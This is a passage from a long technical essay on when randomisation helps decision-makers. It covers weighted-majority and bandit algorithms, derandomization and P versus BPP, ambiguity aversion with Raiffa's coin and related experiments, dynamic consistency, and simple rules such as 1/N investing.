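| **4** | 1/8, 1, 1/2 | 0.125 | 1.5 | B | A | 0.92 |
| **5** | 1/8, 1/2, 1/4 | 0.375 | 0.5 | B | A | 0.57 |
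| **6** | 1/8, 1/4, 1/4 | 0.375 | 0.25 | A | A | 0.40 |

The deterministic version makes three mistakes and the randomised one expects 2.95. Expert 3, the best of them, makes two.

The guarantees come from tracking the total weight, which starts at *n*. Whenever the deterministic learner is wrong, at least half the weight was behind the wrong letter, and halving that part removes at least a quarter of the total. After *M* mistakes the total is therefore at most *n*(3/4)^*M*. If the best expert has made *m* mistakes, its own weight is (1/2)^*m*, and the total can't be smaller than that. So (1/2)^*m* ≤ *n*(3/4)^*M*, and taking logarithms gives

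*M* ≤ 2.41(*m* + log₂ *n*).

For the randomised version, let *F* be the share of the weight behind the wrong letter in a given round. That share is also the learner's chance of a mistake, and the total weight shrinks by the factor 1 − *F*/2. Multiplying these factors over all the rounds and comparing the product with the best expert's weight gives

expected *M* ≤ 1.39*m* + 2 ln *n*.

In the six-round example, the two bounds are 8.6 and 5.0. The first is useless, since nobody can make more than six mistakes in six rounds. Bounds like these become useful on long sequences.

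Yudkowsky points out that a smaller upper bound does not by itself make the randomised version better, because somebody might later prove a tighter bound for the deterministic one. But the randomised version does do better in the worst case. Suppose the learner has only "always A" and "always B" to weigh, and the sequence runs B, A, B, A and so on. If the deterministic version names A when the weights tie, it is wrong in every one of the first 100 rounds. The randomised version's chance of a mistake alternates between 1/2 and 2/3, so it expects about 58 mistakes. Its upper bound is 71, and no future proof can give the deterministic version a bound lower than that.

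The randomised learner can do even better with a gentler penalty. If it multiplies a wrong expert's weight by 1 − *ε* instead of 1/2, the same argument shows that its expected number of mistakes is at most (1 + *ε*)*m* + (ln *n*)/*ε*, for *ε* up to 1/2. Over a long enough run of *T* rounds, setting *ε* to √(ln *n* / *T*) keeps its expected regret against the best expert below 2√(*T* ln *n*). With ten experts and 10,000 rounds, this bound is about 303 mistakes. The expected regret per round shrinks towards zero as *T* grows. No penalty achieves this for the deterministic version, because the opponent can always force it to make twice as many mistakes as the better constant predictor.

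### When the learner sees only its own result

In a bandit problem the learner sees only the result of the arm it chose, whereas in the prediction game it finds out how every expert did. Peter Auer and three colleagues designed the Exp3 algorithm for bandits whose payoffs are set by an adversary. Suppose that in each round the adversary gives each arm a loss between 0 and 1, knowing the learner's rule and history but not which arm it will draw in that round.

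Exp3 keeps a weight for each arm and draws an arm with probability proportional to its weight. If it draws an arm with probability *p* and incurs a loss of *ℓ*, it records a loss of *ℓ*/*p* for that arm and 0 for all the others. Dividing by *p* makes up for the rounds in which the arm isn't drawn. Since *p* × *ℓ*/*p* = *ℓ*, each arm's recorded loss equals its true loss on average. Exp3 then lowers the drawn arm's weight exponentially in the recorded loss. With *K* arms and a well-chosen learning rate, the expected regret over *T* rounds against the best single arm is at most √(2*TK* ln *K*).

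With ten arms and 10,000 rounds, this comes to 679, about twice the figure for a learner that sees every arm's loss. A deterministic learner can do terribly in the same game, because the adversary can put a loss of 1 on the arm the learner is about to pull and 0 on the rest. The learner then loses 10,000, while the best arm loses at most 1,000.

Whether a learner can guarantee doing nearly as well as the best arm in hindsight depends on whether the adversary sees the chosen arm before acting. In the robust bandits of infra-Bayesian theory, the adversary does see it first, so no learner can guarantee this.

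### What the adversary may read

Yudkowsky sees a result like the 1.39 as a warning sign. He follows Jaynes, who thought that for any randomised method there is a nonrandomised one that "delivers better performance but requires more thought". In weighted majority, the learner gets the same feedback and keeps the same weights whatever it predicts, so randomising its predictions brings in no information and can't be a way of exploring. Randomising also looks like a familiar error. If 70% of the cards in a shuffled deck are blue, someone who always guesses blue is wrong 30% of the time, while someone who guesses blue at random 70% of the time is wrong 42% of the time (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7).

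Yudkowsky explains that the proofs assume the worst possible sequence, which behaves like a very intelligent enemy who knows the learner's rule and current weights. The proof for the randomised version also assumes that this enemy doesn't know the random bits. If the enemy had a copy of those bits in advance, the learner would make the same predictions from the same source of noise but lose its better bound. Yudkowsky concludes that randomness helps only by blunting an opponent's intelligence, as it does in rock-paper-scissors against a stronger player. He would replace "worst case" with an adversary who can "read all of your mind except bits designated 'random'".

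The deterministic version should therefore do better on real problems, where outcomes rarely depend on what the algorithm is about to predict, as long as some of the experts are better than chance. One reader simulated experts who erred independently and found that the randomised version did worse on average. Both versions stayed far below their bounds.

The prediction is right for shuffled cards and independent errors. But the sequence B, A, B, A can arise without a telepath, since many ordinary things alternate, and a deterministic learner with a poor set of experts can happen to alternate in time with one. Yudkowsky could reply that a more thoughtful designer would have included an expert that predicts the opposite of the last state. That expert makes at most one mistake on this sequence, as Jaynes's maxim would lead one to expect, but the designer has to think of the pattern first.

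### A hidden block of ones

In the comments on Yudkowsky's post, Scott Aaronson agreed that randomness never helps on average once somebody fixes a probability distribution over inputs, which is the linearity argument again. But he denied that this settles the matter, because a programmer often has no idea what distribution to expect.

In his first example, the task is to determine whether one third or two thirds of the bits in a string are ones. Random sampling gives the right answer with high probability after a few queries, whereas a deterministic method has to read more than two thirds of the string. Readers objected that he had set the deterministic method a harder task, because only that method had to guarantee a correct answer.

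Aaronson's second example avoids this. A string has *n* bits, exactly *n*/4 of them are ones, and all the ones are in the same half. The task is to say which half. Finding a single 1 settles the question with certainty. A deterministic search may find only zeros until it has seen *n*/4 + 1 of them in one half, which rules that half out because the half with the ones has only *n*/4 zeros. For a million bits, this is 250,001 queries. A search that picks positions at random finds a 1 with probability 1/4 each time, so it needs four queries on average. After 20 queries, the chance that it has not found a 1 is (3/4)²⁰, or about 0.3%.

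Some readers still objected that Aaronson was comparing the deterministic search on its worst string with the random search on its average run. If the strings themselves are random, a fixed order of queries works just as well. One reader suggested alternating between the two halves.

Alternating between the halves is slightly better than picking positions at random. If the ones are equally likely to be in either half and fall at random within it, one query in every pair goes to the half with the ones and finds a 1 about half the time. The search then takes about 3.5 queries on average instead of 4, so Jaynes was right in this case that some thought can improve on randomizing. But an opponent who knows the order of the queries can put zeros in all the places the search visits first, and then alternating takes up to 500,001 queries.

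Both sides are correct, and a result from the computer scientist Andrew Yao shows how their claims fit together. Treat each deterministic algorithm as an action and each input as a state. A randomised algorithm is then a mixed strategy, and with finitely many algorithms and inputs the minimax theorem gives

min over *R* of max over *x* of E[cost of *R* on *x*] = max over *D* of min over *A* of E[cost of *A* on an input from *D*],

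where *R* is a randomised algorithm, *x* an input, *D* a distribution over inputs and *A* a deterministic algorithm. Aaronson's side of the argument is on the left, where the algorithm's designer moves first and must be ready for any input. On the right the distribution comes first, and the designer can do without a coin.

For a long string, both sides of the equation are about 3.5 in Aaronson's problem. On the right, the hardest distribution is uniform, and the best reply is to alternate between the halves. On the left, the searcher tosses a coin to pick the starting half, then alternates, choosing positions at random within each half. This takes about 3.5 queries on average for every string.

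The equation doesn't show how to find the deterministic algorithm. *Weak derandomization of weak algorithms* (Shaltiel, 2010) explains that if a randomised algorithm is right on each input with probability 0.99, then some fixed sequence of coin flips makes it right on at least 99% of inputs, because the best sequence can't be worse than the average one. This argument proves that the sequence exists but doesn't produce it. The resulting deterministic algorithm may still fail every time on up to 1% of inputs.

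For some limited kinds of algorithm, Shaltiel constructs the deterministic version by extracting the random bits from the input itself. A search that makes *q* queries and tosses *m* coins becomes a deterministic search with a number of queries proportional to *q* + *m*, if *q* + *m* is small enough compared with the length of the input. The deterministic search is right on most inputs. An earlier construction needed something like *q*²⁴ queries. This is a precise case where Jaynes's extra thought helps, but only for an agent that can accept failing on a few inputs it may not be able to identify.

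### When the prior is wrong

A guarantee of this kind requires that the environment's choice not depend on the current coin toss or on anything that would reveal it, though the choice may depend on anything else. The Bayesian's deterministic rule requires inputs that don't depend on the rule, and a prior that is roughly right about them.

How much harm a wrong prior does depends on the environment. Weighted majority shows this because its deterministic version is a Bayesian method. Suppose an agent believes that one of the experts, it doesn't know which, is right in each round with probability 2/3 and wrong with probability 1/3. Each mistake then halves the weight the agent gives an expert relative to the experts that were right, so predicting the more likely letter is the same as following the weighted majority.

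The bound of 2.41(*m* + log₂ *n*) therefore applies to this Bayesian even if its belief is false. With 16 experts, the best of whom is wrong in 10 rounds out of 1,000, it makes at most 33 mistakes. If the best expert is wrong in 450 rounds, the bound exceeds 1,000 and is useless, while the expected number of mistakes for the randomised version is still at most 629. So a wrong prior does limited harm when at least one expert is good, and randomising is worthwhile when all of them are mediocre.

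The Bayesian may also never notice that something is wrong. Against the opponent who always picks the other letter, with "always A" and "always B" as its experts, it gives itself at least a one-half chance of being right in every round. It expects about 47 mistakes in 100 rounds and makes 100. Its beliefs never change much, because the opponent's A's and B's balance out and none of its hypotheses makes the state depend on its prediction. A Bayesian that included such a hypothesis would soon believe it and would choose to toss a hidden coin. The failure comes from the prior, as it did for the greedy Bayesians that kept pulling the trapped arm.

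This kind of failure can happen without an adversary. Quicksort, a standard sorting method, picks one item from a list, divides the rest into smaller and larger items, and repeats the process on each part. If it always picks the first item, sorting 1,000 items in random order takes about 11,000 comparisons. Lists that are already in order are common, and sorting one of the same length takes 499,500 comparisons.

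A commenter on *The Weighted Majority Algorithm* turned this into a general argument. A short program has a worst input with a short description, namely "the worst input for this program". If simple patterns are likelier than complicated ones, as many Bayesians assume, an ordinary environment has a non-negligible chance of producing that input. Shuffling the list first removes this danger unless something in the environment can predict the shuffle.

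Yudkowsky accepted this as a valid way to save thinking time, but he expected any environment too structured to treat as random to have structure worth exploiting. Aaronson, who also likes to remove randomness where he can, thought that finding the structure was hard and sometimes impossible. They differ little in practice and disagree only about how often a programmer knows enough about the inputs to avoid randomizing.

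### Does randomness speed up computation?

Counting queries doesn't show whether randomness saves computing time. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a deterministic algorithm can solve in polynomial time, meaning time bounded by a fixed power of the input's length. BPP is the corresponding class for randomised algorithms that are wrong with probability at most 1/3 on every input. If P = BPP, randomness never saves more than a polynomial factor on such problems. That would support Jaynes in the setting where his maxim is hardest to check, but it wouldn't change the result about hidden ones, where the gap in queries has already been proved.

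The equality was still unproved in late 2026. *Feasibilism, Explication, and the Cobham-Edmonds Thesis* (July 2026) calls the question unsolved and adds that an overwhelming number of computer scientists believe the two classes are equal, "but do so through clenched teeth". *A Little Derandomization Goes a Long Way* (Chukhin, Gajulapalli and colleagues, November 2026) describes a problem for which randomness still seems indispensable. The task is to decide whether a long formula built from additions and multiplications always equals zero. A randomised algorithm puts in random numbers, and a formula that isn't identically zero will rarely come out as zero. The best known deterministic algorithms for the general problem take exponential time.

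People believe that P = BPP largely because of a 1997 theorem by Russell Impagliazzo and Avi Wigderson. If some problem solvable in exponential time needs exponentially large circuits (networks of simple logic gates), then one can use its difficulty to build a pseudorandom generator, which stretches a short random seed into a long string that no fast algorithm can distinguish from real coin tosses. *Understanding Robust Catalytic Computing* (2026) uses a similar assumption to get seeds whose length is proportional to log *n*. There are only polynomially many seeds that short, so a deterministic algorithm can try them all and take the majority answer.

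Nobody can prove that such large circuits are necessary. According to Chukhin and colleagues, the best lower bound for any problem in P is about 3.5*n* gates. An OpenAI result from 2026 raised the bound for a much larger class of problems, but only to the order of *n*√(log *n*). Anthropic's proof in November that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP, does not show that large circuits are necessary either. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), a post by the theorist Lance Fortnow, explains that algebraic circuits may be much weaker than ordinary ones and that the proof gives no technique for handling the full power of computation. In June, Computational Complexity (2026) predicted that readers would fail if they tried to prove a far weaker result than P = BPP, that every problem in BPP has a deterministic algorithm that takes less than exponential time.

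The corresponding question for memory was settled in October, when OpenAI proved that, with logarithmic memory, deterministic algorithms can solve every yes-or-no problem that randomised ones can. Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) lists this result among 372 open problems solved in one release. Computational Complexity's *Complexity and Lean* (2026) records that a version for the proof checker Lean had followed by mid-October.

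This is consistent with Icard's example of the restaurant owner, who needed a coin to count different visitors without keeping a list. The theorem's machines can reread their input as often as they like, but the owner sees each arrival only once. Shaltiel notes that trying every seed in turn fails for an algorithm that reads its input in a single pass, because it would have to reread the input for each seed.

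## Should an agent keep to its mixture or plan after learning more?

An agent that values a coin toss for its guarantee loses that guarantee once the coin lands. In the matching problem with the probability of state A between 0.4 and 0.7, maximin expected utility values the even mixture at 5, action A at 4 and action B at 3. Whichever action the coin selects, the agent values it less than the toss, even though it has learned nothing about the state. An observation can make a whole policy less attractive in the same way. Both problems arise when the worst distribution for one part of the plan differs from the worst distribution for the whole plan.

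### After the coin lands

Zollman points out that, oddly, the agent would rather not find out how the coin landed and, once it knows, would rather toss again. The traveller with the tight connection can ask a friend to toss the coin and book the flight, but if the friend tells her the result, she considers herself worse off. She may also regret the toss. In the matching problem, a coin that lands on B leaves the agent with an option worth 3 when it could have had A, worth 4.

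Wanting to toss again can leave an agent worse off. After the coin lands on A, the agent would pay up to 1 unit of utility for another toss, and after it lands on B, up to 2. Suppose somebody charges 0.9 for each new toss. An agent that does not look ahead pays every time, because another toss is always worth at least 1 to it, however much it has already paid. After six new tosses it has paid 5.4, which is more than the mixture was worth.

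The problem can also arise when the agent knows the probabilities. The philosopher Lara Buchak's theory lets such an agent weight them according to its attitude to risk. In Zollman's example, one gamble loses 10 with probability 0.1 and otherwise wins 2, and another wins 10 with probability 0.1 and otherwise loses 2. One risk-loving agent values these at about 1.4 and 1.8, but values a coin that picks the first with probability 0.517 and otherwise the second at about 2.4. If the coin picks the first, the agent wishes it had taken the second.

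Tossing a coin to stop someone else from predicting a choice need not cause such regret. If Death could read the man's mind only before the toss, the man is as likely to survive after seeing the result as before, and has no reason to toss again. If Death can also read his mind while he acts on the result, the coin no longer protects him and he will want to toss again.

### The coin and the unknown probability

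The value of 5 assumes that one unknown probability applies however the coin lands. Suppose the agent takes A on heads and B on tails. If the probability can depend on the coin, the worst case is 0.4 after heads and 0.7 after tails. The expected payoff is then

½ × 4 + ½ × 3 = 3.5,

which is less than the 4 that A guarantees alone. Such an agent should not toss the coin.

Economists usually describe the difference as one of timing. The urn's contents can depend on the coin if an adversary fills it after seeing the toss, but not if somebody filled it beforehand. Timing matters only because of this dependence, so the agent is just as safe if somebody fills the urn after the toss without seeing or predicting the coin.

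Raiffa took the favourable case for granted, according to Saito (2014), in *Preferences for Flexibility and Randomization under Uncertainty*. A person can evaluate his coin for each colour of ball, and find an even chance of winning both times. But the person can also evaluate it for each side of the coin, and find an ambiguous bet both times. Saito considers both ways legitimate and gives the first a weight *δ* between 0 and 1. A randomised action is then worth

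*δ* × (worst case of the mixture) + (1 − *δ*) × (average of the actions' own worst cases).

For the even mixture this is 5*δ* + 3.5(1 − *δ*), or 3.5 + 1.5*δ*, which exceeds 4 when *δ* is above 1/3. Below 1/3, the agent does best by always taking A. A coin biased towards A never beats both "always A" and the fair coin, because the value changes linearly between them.

People may toss coins in their heads, which researchers can't observe, so Saito infers *δ* from how much an agent values having more options. An agent with *δ* = 1 would sacrifice up to 1 unit of utility to keep B available alongside A, even though B alone is worth less than A.

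This also affects what an experimenter can observe with Ellsberg's urns. Suppose an agent puts the chance of red in the unknown urn between 0.3 and 0.7, and the prize is worth 1. If the experimenter chooses the colour, the agent will pay up to 0.2 to bet on the known urn instead. If the agent chooses the colour, it will pay at most (1 − *δ*) × 0.4 / 2. This is 0.1 when *δ* is one half and 0 when *δ* is 1, so letting the agent choose can hide ambiguity aversion in an agent that fully trusts its coin.

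In *Randomization and Ambiguity Aversion*, Ke and Zhang (2020) model an agent who believes that an unknown scenario is already in place before the agent moves. Each scenario is a set of distributions, and which distribution in the set applies is settled only after the move. Flipping a coin can protect the agent only against uncertainty about the scenario. For example, the probability of state A might be between 0.4 and 0.55 in one scenario and between 0.55 and 0.7 in the other.

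| Scenario | Action A | Action B | Even mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0.4 to 0.55** | 4 | 4.5 | 4.25 |
| **0.55 to 0.7** | 5.5 | 3 | 4.25 |
| **Lowest** | 4 | 3 | 4.25 |

The mixture is worth more than either action but less than 5. It would be worth 3.5 if a single scenario covered the whole range, and 5 if each scenario contained only one probability.

Monet and Vergopoulos (2023), in *Ambiguity, Randomization and the Timing of Resolution of Uncertainty*, defend the view on which the coin comes first. They consider a bet that pays $10 if a coin lands heads and a ball drawn from an urn of unknown contents is red, or if the coin lands tails and the ball is black. One can see this as a coin toss that determines which of two ambiguous bets you get, which sounds like an improvement. One can equally see it as a draw from the urn that determines whether you bet on heads or tails, and somebody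 who dislikes ambiguity might well object to using the urn to decide between two fair bets. Monet and Vergopoulos hold that the two orders are equally plausible in general, and that the choice between them is subjective when a problem doesn't specify one.

That seems too generous when the agent knows that the urn has already been filled and nobody rigged the coin, because the urn's contents then can't vary with the coin. An agent that includes distributions in which they do is being more pessimistic than its evidence requires. But this settles only what the toss is worth beforehand, since the agent still has an ambiguous bet once the coin has landed.

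Tossing a coin to choose between two actions before the state is resolved might even be worth less than either action. Akita and Nakamura (2025), in *Randomization and ambiguity perception*, imagine someone who can bet on the temperature in Athens or in Beijing and knows little about either city. A bet on Athens requires them to think only about Athens, but a coin toss between the two bets makes both cities relevant and still leaves them with an ambiguous bet.

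In Akita and Nakamura's model, the agent chooses which set of distributions to use. It prefers sets that make its prospects look better, but narrower sets may take more mental effort. In one of their examples, adapted here to the matching problem, no set takes extra effort, and the agent may use any range of width 0.5 for the probability of state A. It uses 0.5 to 1 to evaluate action A and 0 to 0.5 to evaluate action B, so each action is worth 5. To evaluate a coin toss between them, it must use one range for both. With 0.25 to 0.75, each action is worth 2.5, and every other permitted range gives the same average. A coin toss that comes before the state is therefore worth 2.5, while one that comes after it is worth 5.

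When this agent chooses among single actions, it behaves exactly like a Bayesian with a prior of one half. Its choices can differ from the Bayesian's only when it is offered a coin toss before the state is settled.

### Do ambiguity-averse people choose to randomise?

Ambiguity-averse people who believed that a coin protected them should want to use one, but early experiments gave little sign of this. Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang (2024), in *Randomization advice and ambiguity aversion*, describe three experiments that offered people Raiffa's coin, including one by Dominiak and Schnedler in 2011. Very few people used the coin, and more people chose an option that was worse than the coin in every state. People also didn't seem to care whether the coin was flipped before or after the state was determined.

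Kuzmics and colleagues suspected that many people had not understood what the coin does. In their experiment, 364 students in California each made one bet that could win $10. One box held 49 white and 51 red balls, and the other held 100 green and yellow balls in unknown proportion. Students could bet on white, green or yellow. Some groups could also use a coin toss to pick between green and yellow. A fellow student drew the balls first and then tossed the coin. This is Raiffa's coin, and betting with it wins half the time, so it makes no sense to bet on white, which wins 49% of the time, when the coin is available.

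Some groups first watched one or two short videos. One video gave Raiffa's argument for flipping the coin. The other explained that once the coin has landed, the chance of winning the resulting bet is unknown. The two videos correspond to the two ways of evaluating a coin flip that Saito distinguishes.

| Videos | Bet on white, no coin offered | Bet on white, coin offered | Chose the coin |
|---|---|---|---|
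| **None** | 45% | 37% | 26% |
| **For the coin** | 27% | 29% | 67% |
| **Against the coin** | Not tested | 41% | 41% |
| **Both** | 58% | 23% | 55% |

Among students who saw no video, more made the inferior bet on white than chose the coin. Students who heard both arguments chose the coin about twice as often as those who heard neither. Even students who saw the video against the coin chose it more often than those who saw no video, perhaps because the video drew attention to the option, but with about 50 students in each group, this difference could be due to chance.

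When no coin was on offer, 58% of students who saw both videos bet on white, which no single prior can justify. Kuzmics and colleagues conclude that up to 35% of their subjects, the difference between 58% and 23%, would value a device that commits them to a random choice, because they cannot satisfactorily commit themselves. That fits Zollman's worry, since these people accept a coin toss when somebody else carries out the result but don't trust one they make in their heads. But the estimate comes from comparing different groups of students, so it doesn't show that any particular student would behave in both ways.

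People can also benefit from randomization they did not ask for. Experimenters often have each subject make several choices and then pay for one at random. *Randomize at Your Own Risk* (Baillon, Halevy and Li, 2022) tested whether this payment method hides ambiguity aversion. Its 434 subjects saw a bag with one red and one blue chip, and another with two chips of unknown colours. A correct bet on the known bag paid €10, and one on the unknown bag paid €10.20.

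In the control group, each subject picked a colour and then a bag. Half bet on the known bag, giving up the extra 20 cents offered on the unknown one. In other groups, subjects chose a bag for red and a bag for blue, and a die determined which choice counted. A subject who picks the unknown bag both times has an even chance of €10.20 whatever chip is drawn, so the die removes the ambiguity just as Raiffa's coin does. Only 25% picked the known bag both times when the die was rolled after the draw from the bags, and 29% did so when it was rolled before the subjects chose. The difference between these two groups could easily be due to chance. Two more groups, who made six choices each, gave similar results.

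About half the ambiguity-averse subjects behaved as if they had combined their choices into one hedge, while the other half treated each choice separately. Those who hedged seemed not to care about the order. But in both groups the unknown bag's contents were fixed before the experiment began, so they could not depend on the die. The theories of Saito and of Ke and Zhang could therefore accommodate both results.

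A follow-up with 215 subjects came closer to testing those theories by filling the bag after the random draw that selected which choice counted. According to the theories, the draw should then have been useless as a hedge. The share of subjects who revealed ambiguity aversion was still 11 percentage points lower than in groups without the draw. This is weak evidence against the theories (*p* = 0.093), partly because the pandemic stopped the study well short of its planned 80 subjects per group. In the groups without a random draw, filling the bag after the subjects had chosen made no detectable difference, which suggests that they had not been randomizing mentally.

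Studies with known probabilities disagree about whether people like to randomise. *Deliberate Randomization under Risk* (Loseto and Lucia, 2023) cites experiments in which many people randomised deliberately, mainly to hedge and diversify. In an experiment that Adeney preregistered in 2025, fewer than 15% of observations were consistent with a preference for mixtures, while about 75% were consistent with stochastic choice. Neither result shows how people treat ambiguity, but the second suggests that people whose choices vary are not always hedging deliberately.

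### Credal sets that an agent can rebuild step by step

An agent is dynamically consistent if the plan it judges best at the start still seems best to it when the time comes to act. Saito cites a 2014 result by Eichberger, Grant and Kelsey that a dynamically consistent agent has no preference for randomising. The matching problem shows why. If the agent's values after the toss are 4 and 3, and its earlier judgement must agree with them, the toss can't be worth more than 4.

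The same reasoning applies to any observation, and a condition called rectangularity makes it precise. A credal set over observations and states allows certain distributions over the observations and, after each observation, certain distributions over the states. The set is rectangular if it contains every joint distribution that can be formed by combining one of its distributions over observations with one of its distributions over states for each observation.

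The set that makes the coin worth 5 fails this test. After either heads or tails, the probability of state A may be anything from 0.4 to 0.7. Every distribution in the original set gives state A the same probability after both results, but rebuilding the set from these ranges also allows 0.4 after heads and 0.7 after tails. The rebuilt set is the one that makes the coin worth 3.5.

Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider showed in 2003 that an agent using maximin expected utility, and conditioning each distribution separately, stays consistent if its credal set is rectangular. The value of a policy *π* then splits up much as it does for a Bayesian:

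V(*π*) = min over *m* of Σₒ *m*(*o*) [min over *k* in *K*ₒ of Σₛ *k*(*s*) *u*(*π*(*o*), *s*)].

Here *m* is an allowed distribution over observations, and *K*ₒ is the set of allowed distributions over states after observation *o*. Raising the part in square brackets never lowers the total, so the agent can maximise each part after seeing the observation. With the rebuilt set, both the planner and the agent that waits choose A whether the coin lands heads or tails. With the original set, the planner follows the coin, which has a value of 5, while the agent that waits chooses A in both cases, which has a value of 4.

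Rebuilding the set to make the agent consistent can add distributions that the agent has good reason to rule out. For Ellsberg's three-colour urn, the rebuilt set would allow the chance of red to be 1/9 when the agent knows it is 1/3. Whether a set is rectangular also depends on the order in which the agent learns things. If the agent learned the state before seeing the coin, the original set for the matching problem would be rectangular, since the coin is fair in either state. This is why the order of coin and state appeared to matter so much.

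Engineers face the same condition in robust Markov decision processes. In an ordinary Markov decision process, the agent's current situation and action determine the probabilities of what happens next. In a robust one, they determine only a set of probability distributions, and the agent plans for the worst of them. Appel and Kosoy explain that researchers often use these models to train an agent in a simulator before deploying it in the physical world. The models allow the real probabilities to differ from the simulated ones by a limited amount.

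Garud Iyengar showed in 2005 that step-by-step calculation works in such problems if the worst case can be chosen separately for each situation and action. The agent works backwards and takes the action with the best worst case in each situation. As in a robust bandit problem, it never needs to choose at random. In the matching problem, this assumption lets the probability be 0.4 when the agent takes A and 0.7 when it takes B.

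Wolfram Wiesemann, Daniel Kuhn and Berç Rustem studied weaker assumptions in 2013. If the worst case is separate for each situation but must be the same for all actions there, step-by-step calculation still works, but the best policy may be random, as in the matching problem with the coin worth 5. Without this separation, the best policy may also need memory, and finding it is NP-hard in general.

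A two-round version of the matching problem shows what memory can add. Suppose state A has a probability of either 0.2 or 0.8, the same in both rounds, and the agent has no idea which. It sees the first state before choosing again. If it tosses a fair coin in the first round and then names whichever state it saw, it expects 5 in the first round and

10 × (0.8² + 0.2²) = 6.8

in the second. This guarantees 11.8 in total, whichever probability is right. No policy without memory guarantees more than 10, and neither does any deterministic policy.

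An agent that chooses step by step misses this gain. Its credal set contains every weighting of the two hypotheses, including those that make one of them certain, so after it sees state A, the probability of another A can still be anything from 0.2 to 0.8. It therefore tosses a coin again and is guaranteed 10 in total. Making the set rectangular would remove the inconsistency by letting the probability change between rounds, but that would also lower the planner's guarantee to 10.

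### Foresight, resolve or a single prior

A sophisticated agent deals with the inconsistency by predicting what it will want to do later and considering only plans that it will carry out. In the one-round problem, it knows that it would take A however the coin landed, so it takes A at once. This guarantees it 4 units of utility, instead of the 5 it could guarantee by binding itself to the coin's result. It would give as much as 1 unit for a way to do so, such as a machine that tosses the coin and acts on the result without showing it to the agent. Nobody can charge this agent for endless new tosses, because it foresees them too.

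The philosopher Edward McClennen defended resolute choice, in which the agent carries out a plan because it was the best one when the agent adopted it. If the coin lands on B, the resolute agent takes B, although A now has the better worst case. The agent keeps the value of 5 without needing a machine. The updateless agent that pays in counterfactual mugging is also resolute, as is an infra-Bayesian agent, whose offset keeps the other side of the coin in the calculation. An absent-minded driver who sticks to his plan at the exit is resolute too, although his temptation to deviate comes from memory loss rather than ambiguity.

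Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein argued in 2009 that the better response is to reject ambiguity aversion, because it can lead people to avoid free information or to let payoffs that are no longer possible affect their choices, much as people do with sunk costs. They explained Ellsberg's results as a habit that people learn in ordinary life, where somebody offering a bet with unknown odds may have rigged the odds, and then misapply in the laboratory.

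Marciano Siniscalchi replied that avoiding information can be a reasonable trade-off. Information and commitment both have value under ambiguity, and an agent may have to give up one to get the other. The coin is an easy case, because its result carries no information about the state and the agent loses nothing by not looking. The two-round problem is harder, because the agent must see the first state to use it, and it has no way to bind itself to naming that state again.

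This reply works better for the sophisticated agent than for the resolute one, which does act on payoffs it can no longer receive. The experiments do not settle the dispute either. Explanations changed many people's choices, as one would expect if some were mistakes. But when people were not offered a coin, hearing both arguments did not make them bet on white less often.

Resolve is also harder to justify for the coin than for counterfactual mugging. In counterfactual mugging, an agent that would pay on tails receives more money when the coin lands heads. In the matching problem, what the agent would do on tails has no effect on what it gets on heads. Over many independent rounds with the same unknown probability, an agent that follows the coin averages 5 per round, and one that always takes A averages between 4 and 7. Following the coin therefore yields 1 more per round than always taking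 A if the probability is at its lowest, and 2 less if it is at its highest. An agent has reason to accept that trade-off only if it cares about the worst case before the toss, and it has reason to take B when the coin selects it only if it still judges by that standard afterwards.

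## Do fixed rules and spread bets beat fine-tuned choices in practice?

Most field evidence on whether a fixed policy can beat choices tuned to each situation comes from investors and plants. A fixed policy can do well because it randomises, spreads resources over several options, or relies on fewer estimates. Many of the gains that people credit to randomness come from spreading resources or relying on fewer estimates.

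### When to ignore a signal

In 1983 the economist Ronald Heiner argued that an agent can do better by giving up some of its possible responses. Langlois (1986), in *Coherence and Flexibility*, explains the condition. Suppose an agent has a usual action and can switch to another when a signal seems to call for it. Switching is right with probability *p*. It gains *g* when it is right and costs *l* when it is wrong. The agent switches with probability *r* when it should and with probability *w* when it shouldn't. The ability to switch is worth having if

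*prg* − (1 − *p*)*wl* > 0,

which rearranges to

*r*/*w* > [(1 − *p*)/*p*] × (*l*/*g*).

The left side measures how reliably the agent responds, and the right side is the reliability it needs. It needs to be more reliable when the response is rarely appropriate or when a mistake does more harm.

Suppose an agent in the matching problem takes A unless the lamp is green, and the lamp is right 80% of the time. Then *r* is 0.8, *w* is 0.2, and their ratio is 4. The gain and the loss are both 10, so if state B has a probability of 0.1, the threshold is 0.9/0.1 = 9. The ratio is below the threshold, so the agent should ignore the lamp. Always taking A is worth 9, while following the lamp is worth 8. If state B has a probability of 0.3, the threshold falls to about 2.3, and the agent should follow the lamp, which is still worth 8, because always taking A is now worth only 7.

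A Bayesian agent doesn't need a special rule for this. With the prior of 0.1, green raises its probability for state B only to 0.31, so it stays with A. Heiner's condition matters for agents that misread signals or overreact to them, because *r* and *w* then include their own mistakes. An agent that can't judge on the spot whether to trust its response can still rule that response out in advance, but it will then lack some actions that would help in rare conditions, according to the Living Economics website's summary of Heiner's article.

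Langlois adds an all-purpose action to three specialised ones. A specialised action yields 3 if it matches the environment and nothing otherwise, while the all-purpose action always yields 2. An agent that would match the environment less than two thirds of the time should therefore take the all-purpose action. An agent's behaviour is predictable both when the environment never changes, because it repeats one specialised action, and when the environment is too volatile to follow, because it always takes the all-purpose one. It varies its actions only at intermediate levels of volatility.

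Heiner concluded that uncertainty makes behaviour predictable. This follows from the inequality only if agents also become less reliable as their environment becomes more volatile, which is plausible but has to be checked case by case. Where the inequality favours ignoring a signal, the agent gains by simplifying, not by randomising or spreading bets.

### Equal shares against fourteen models

Harry Markowitz's 1952 theory of investment is a method for dividing money among assets, given their average returns and how much those returns vary, separately and together. In practice the investor has to estimate all of these quantities, which for 25 assets means 25 average returns and 325 variances and covariances. An investor who follows the simplest alternative, the 1/N rule, puts an equal share in each of the *N* assets and doesn't have to estimate any of them.

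*Optimal Versus Naive Diversification* (DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal, 2009) tested 14 optimising models against this rule on seven sets of monthly returns. The data covered US sectors and industries, national stock indexes, and portfolios of US stocks grouped by characteristics such as company size. For each month, the researchers estimated a model's inputs from the previous 60 or 120 months, used the model to decide how much of the portfolio to put in each asset, and recorded the following month's return.

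No model was consistently better than equal shares on any of three measures. The first, the Sharpe ratio, is the average return above the risk-free rate divided by the standard deviation of returns. The second, the certainty-equivalent return, is the safe return that an investor would accept in place of the risky portfolio. The third, turnover, is the amount of trading a strategy requires.

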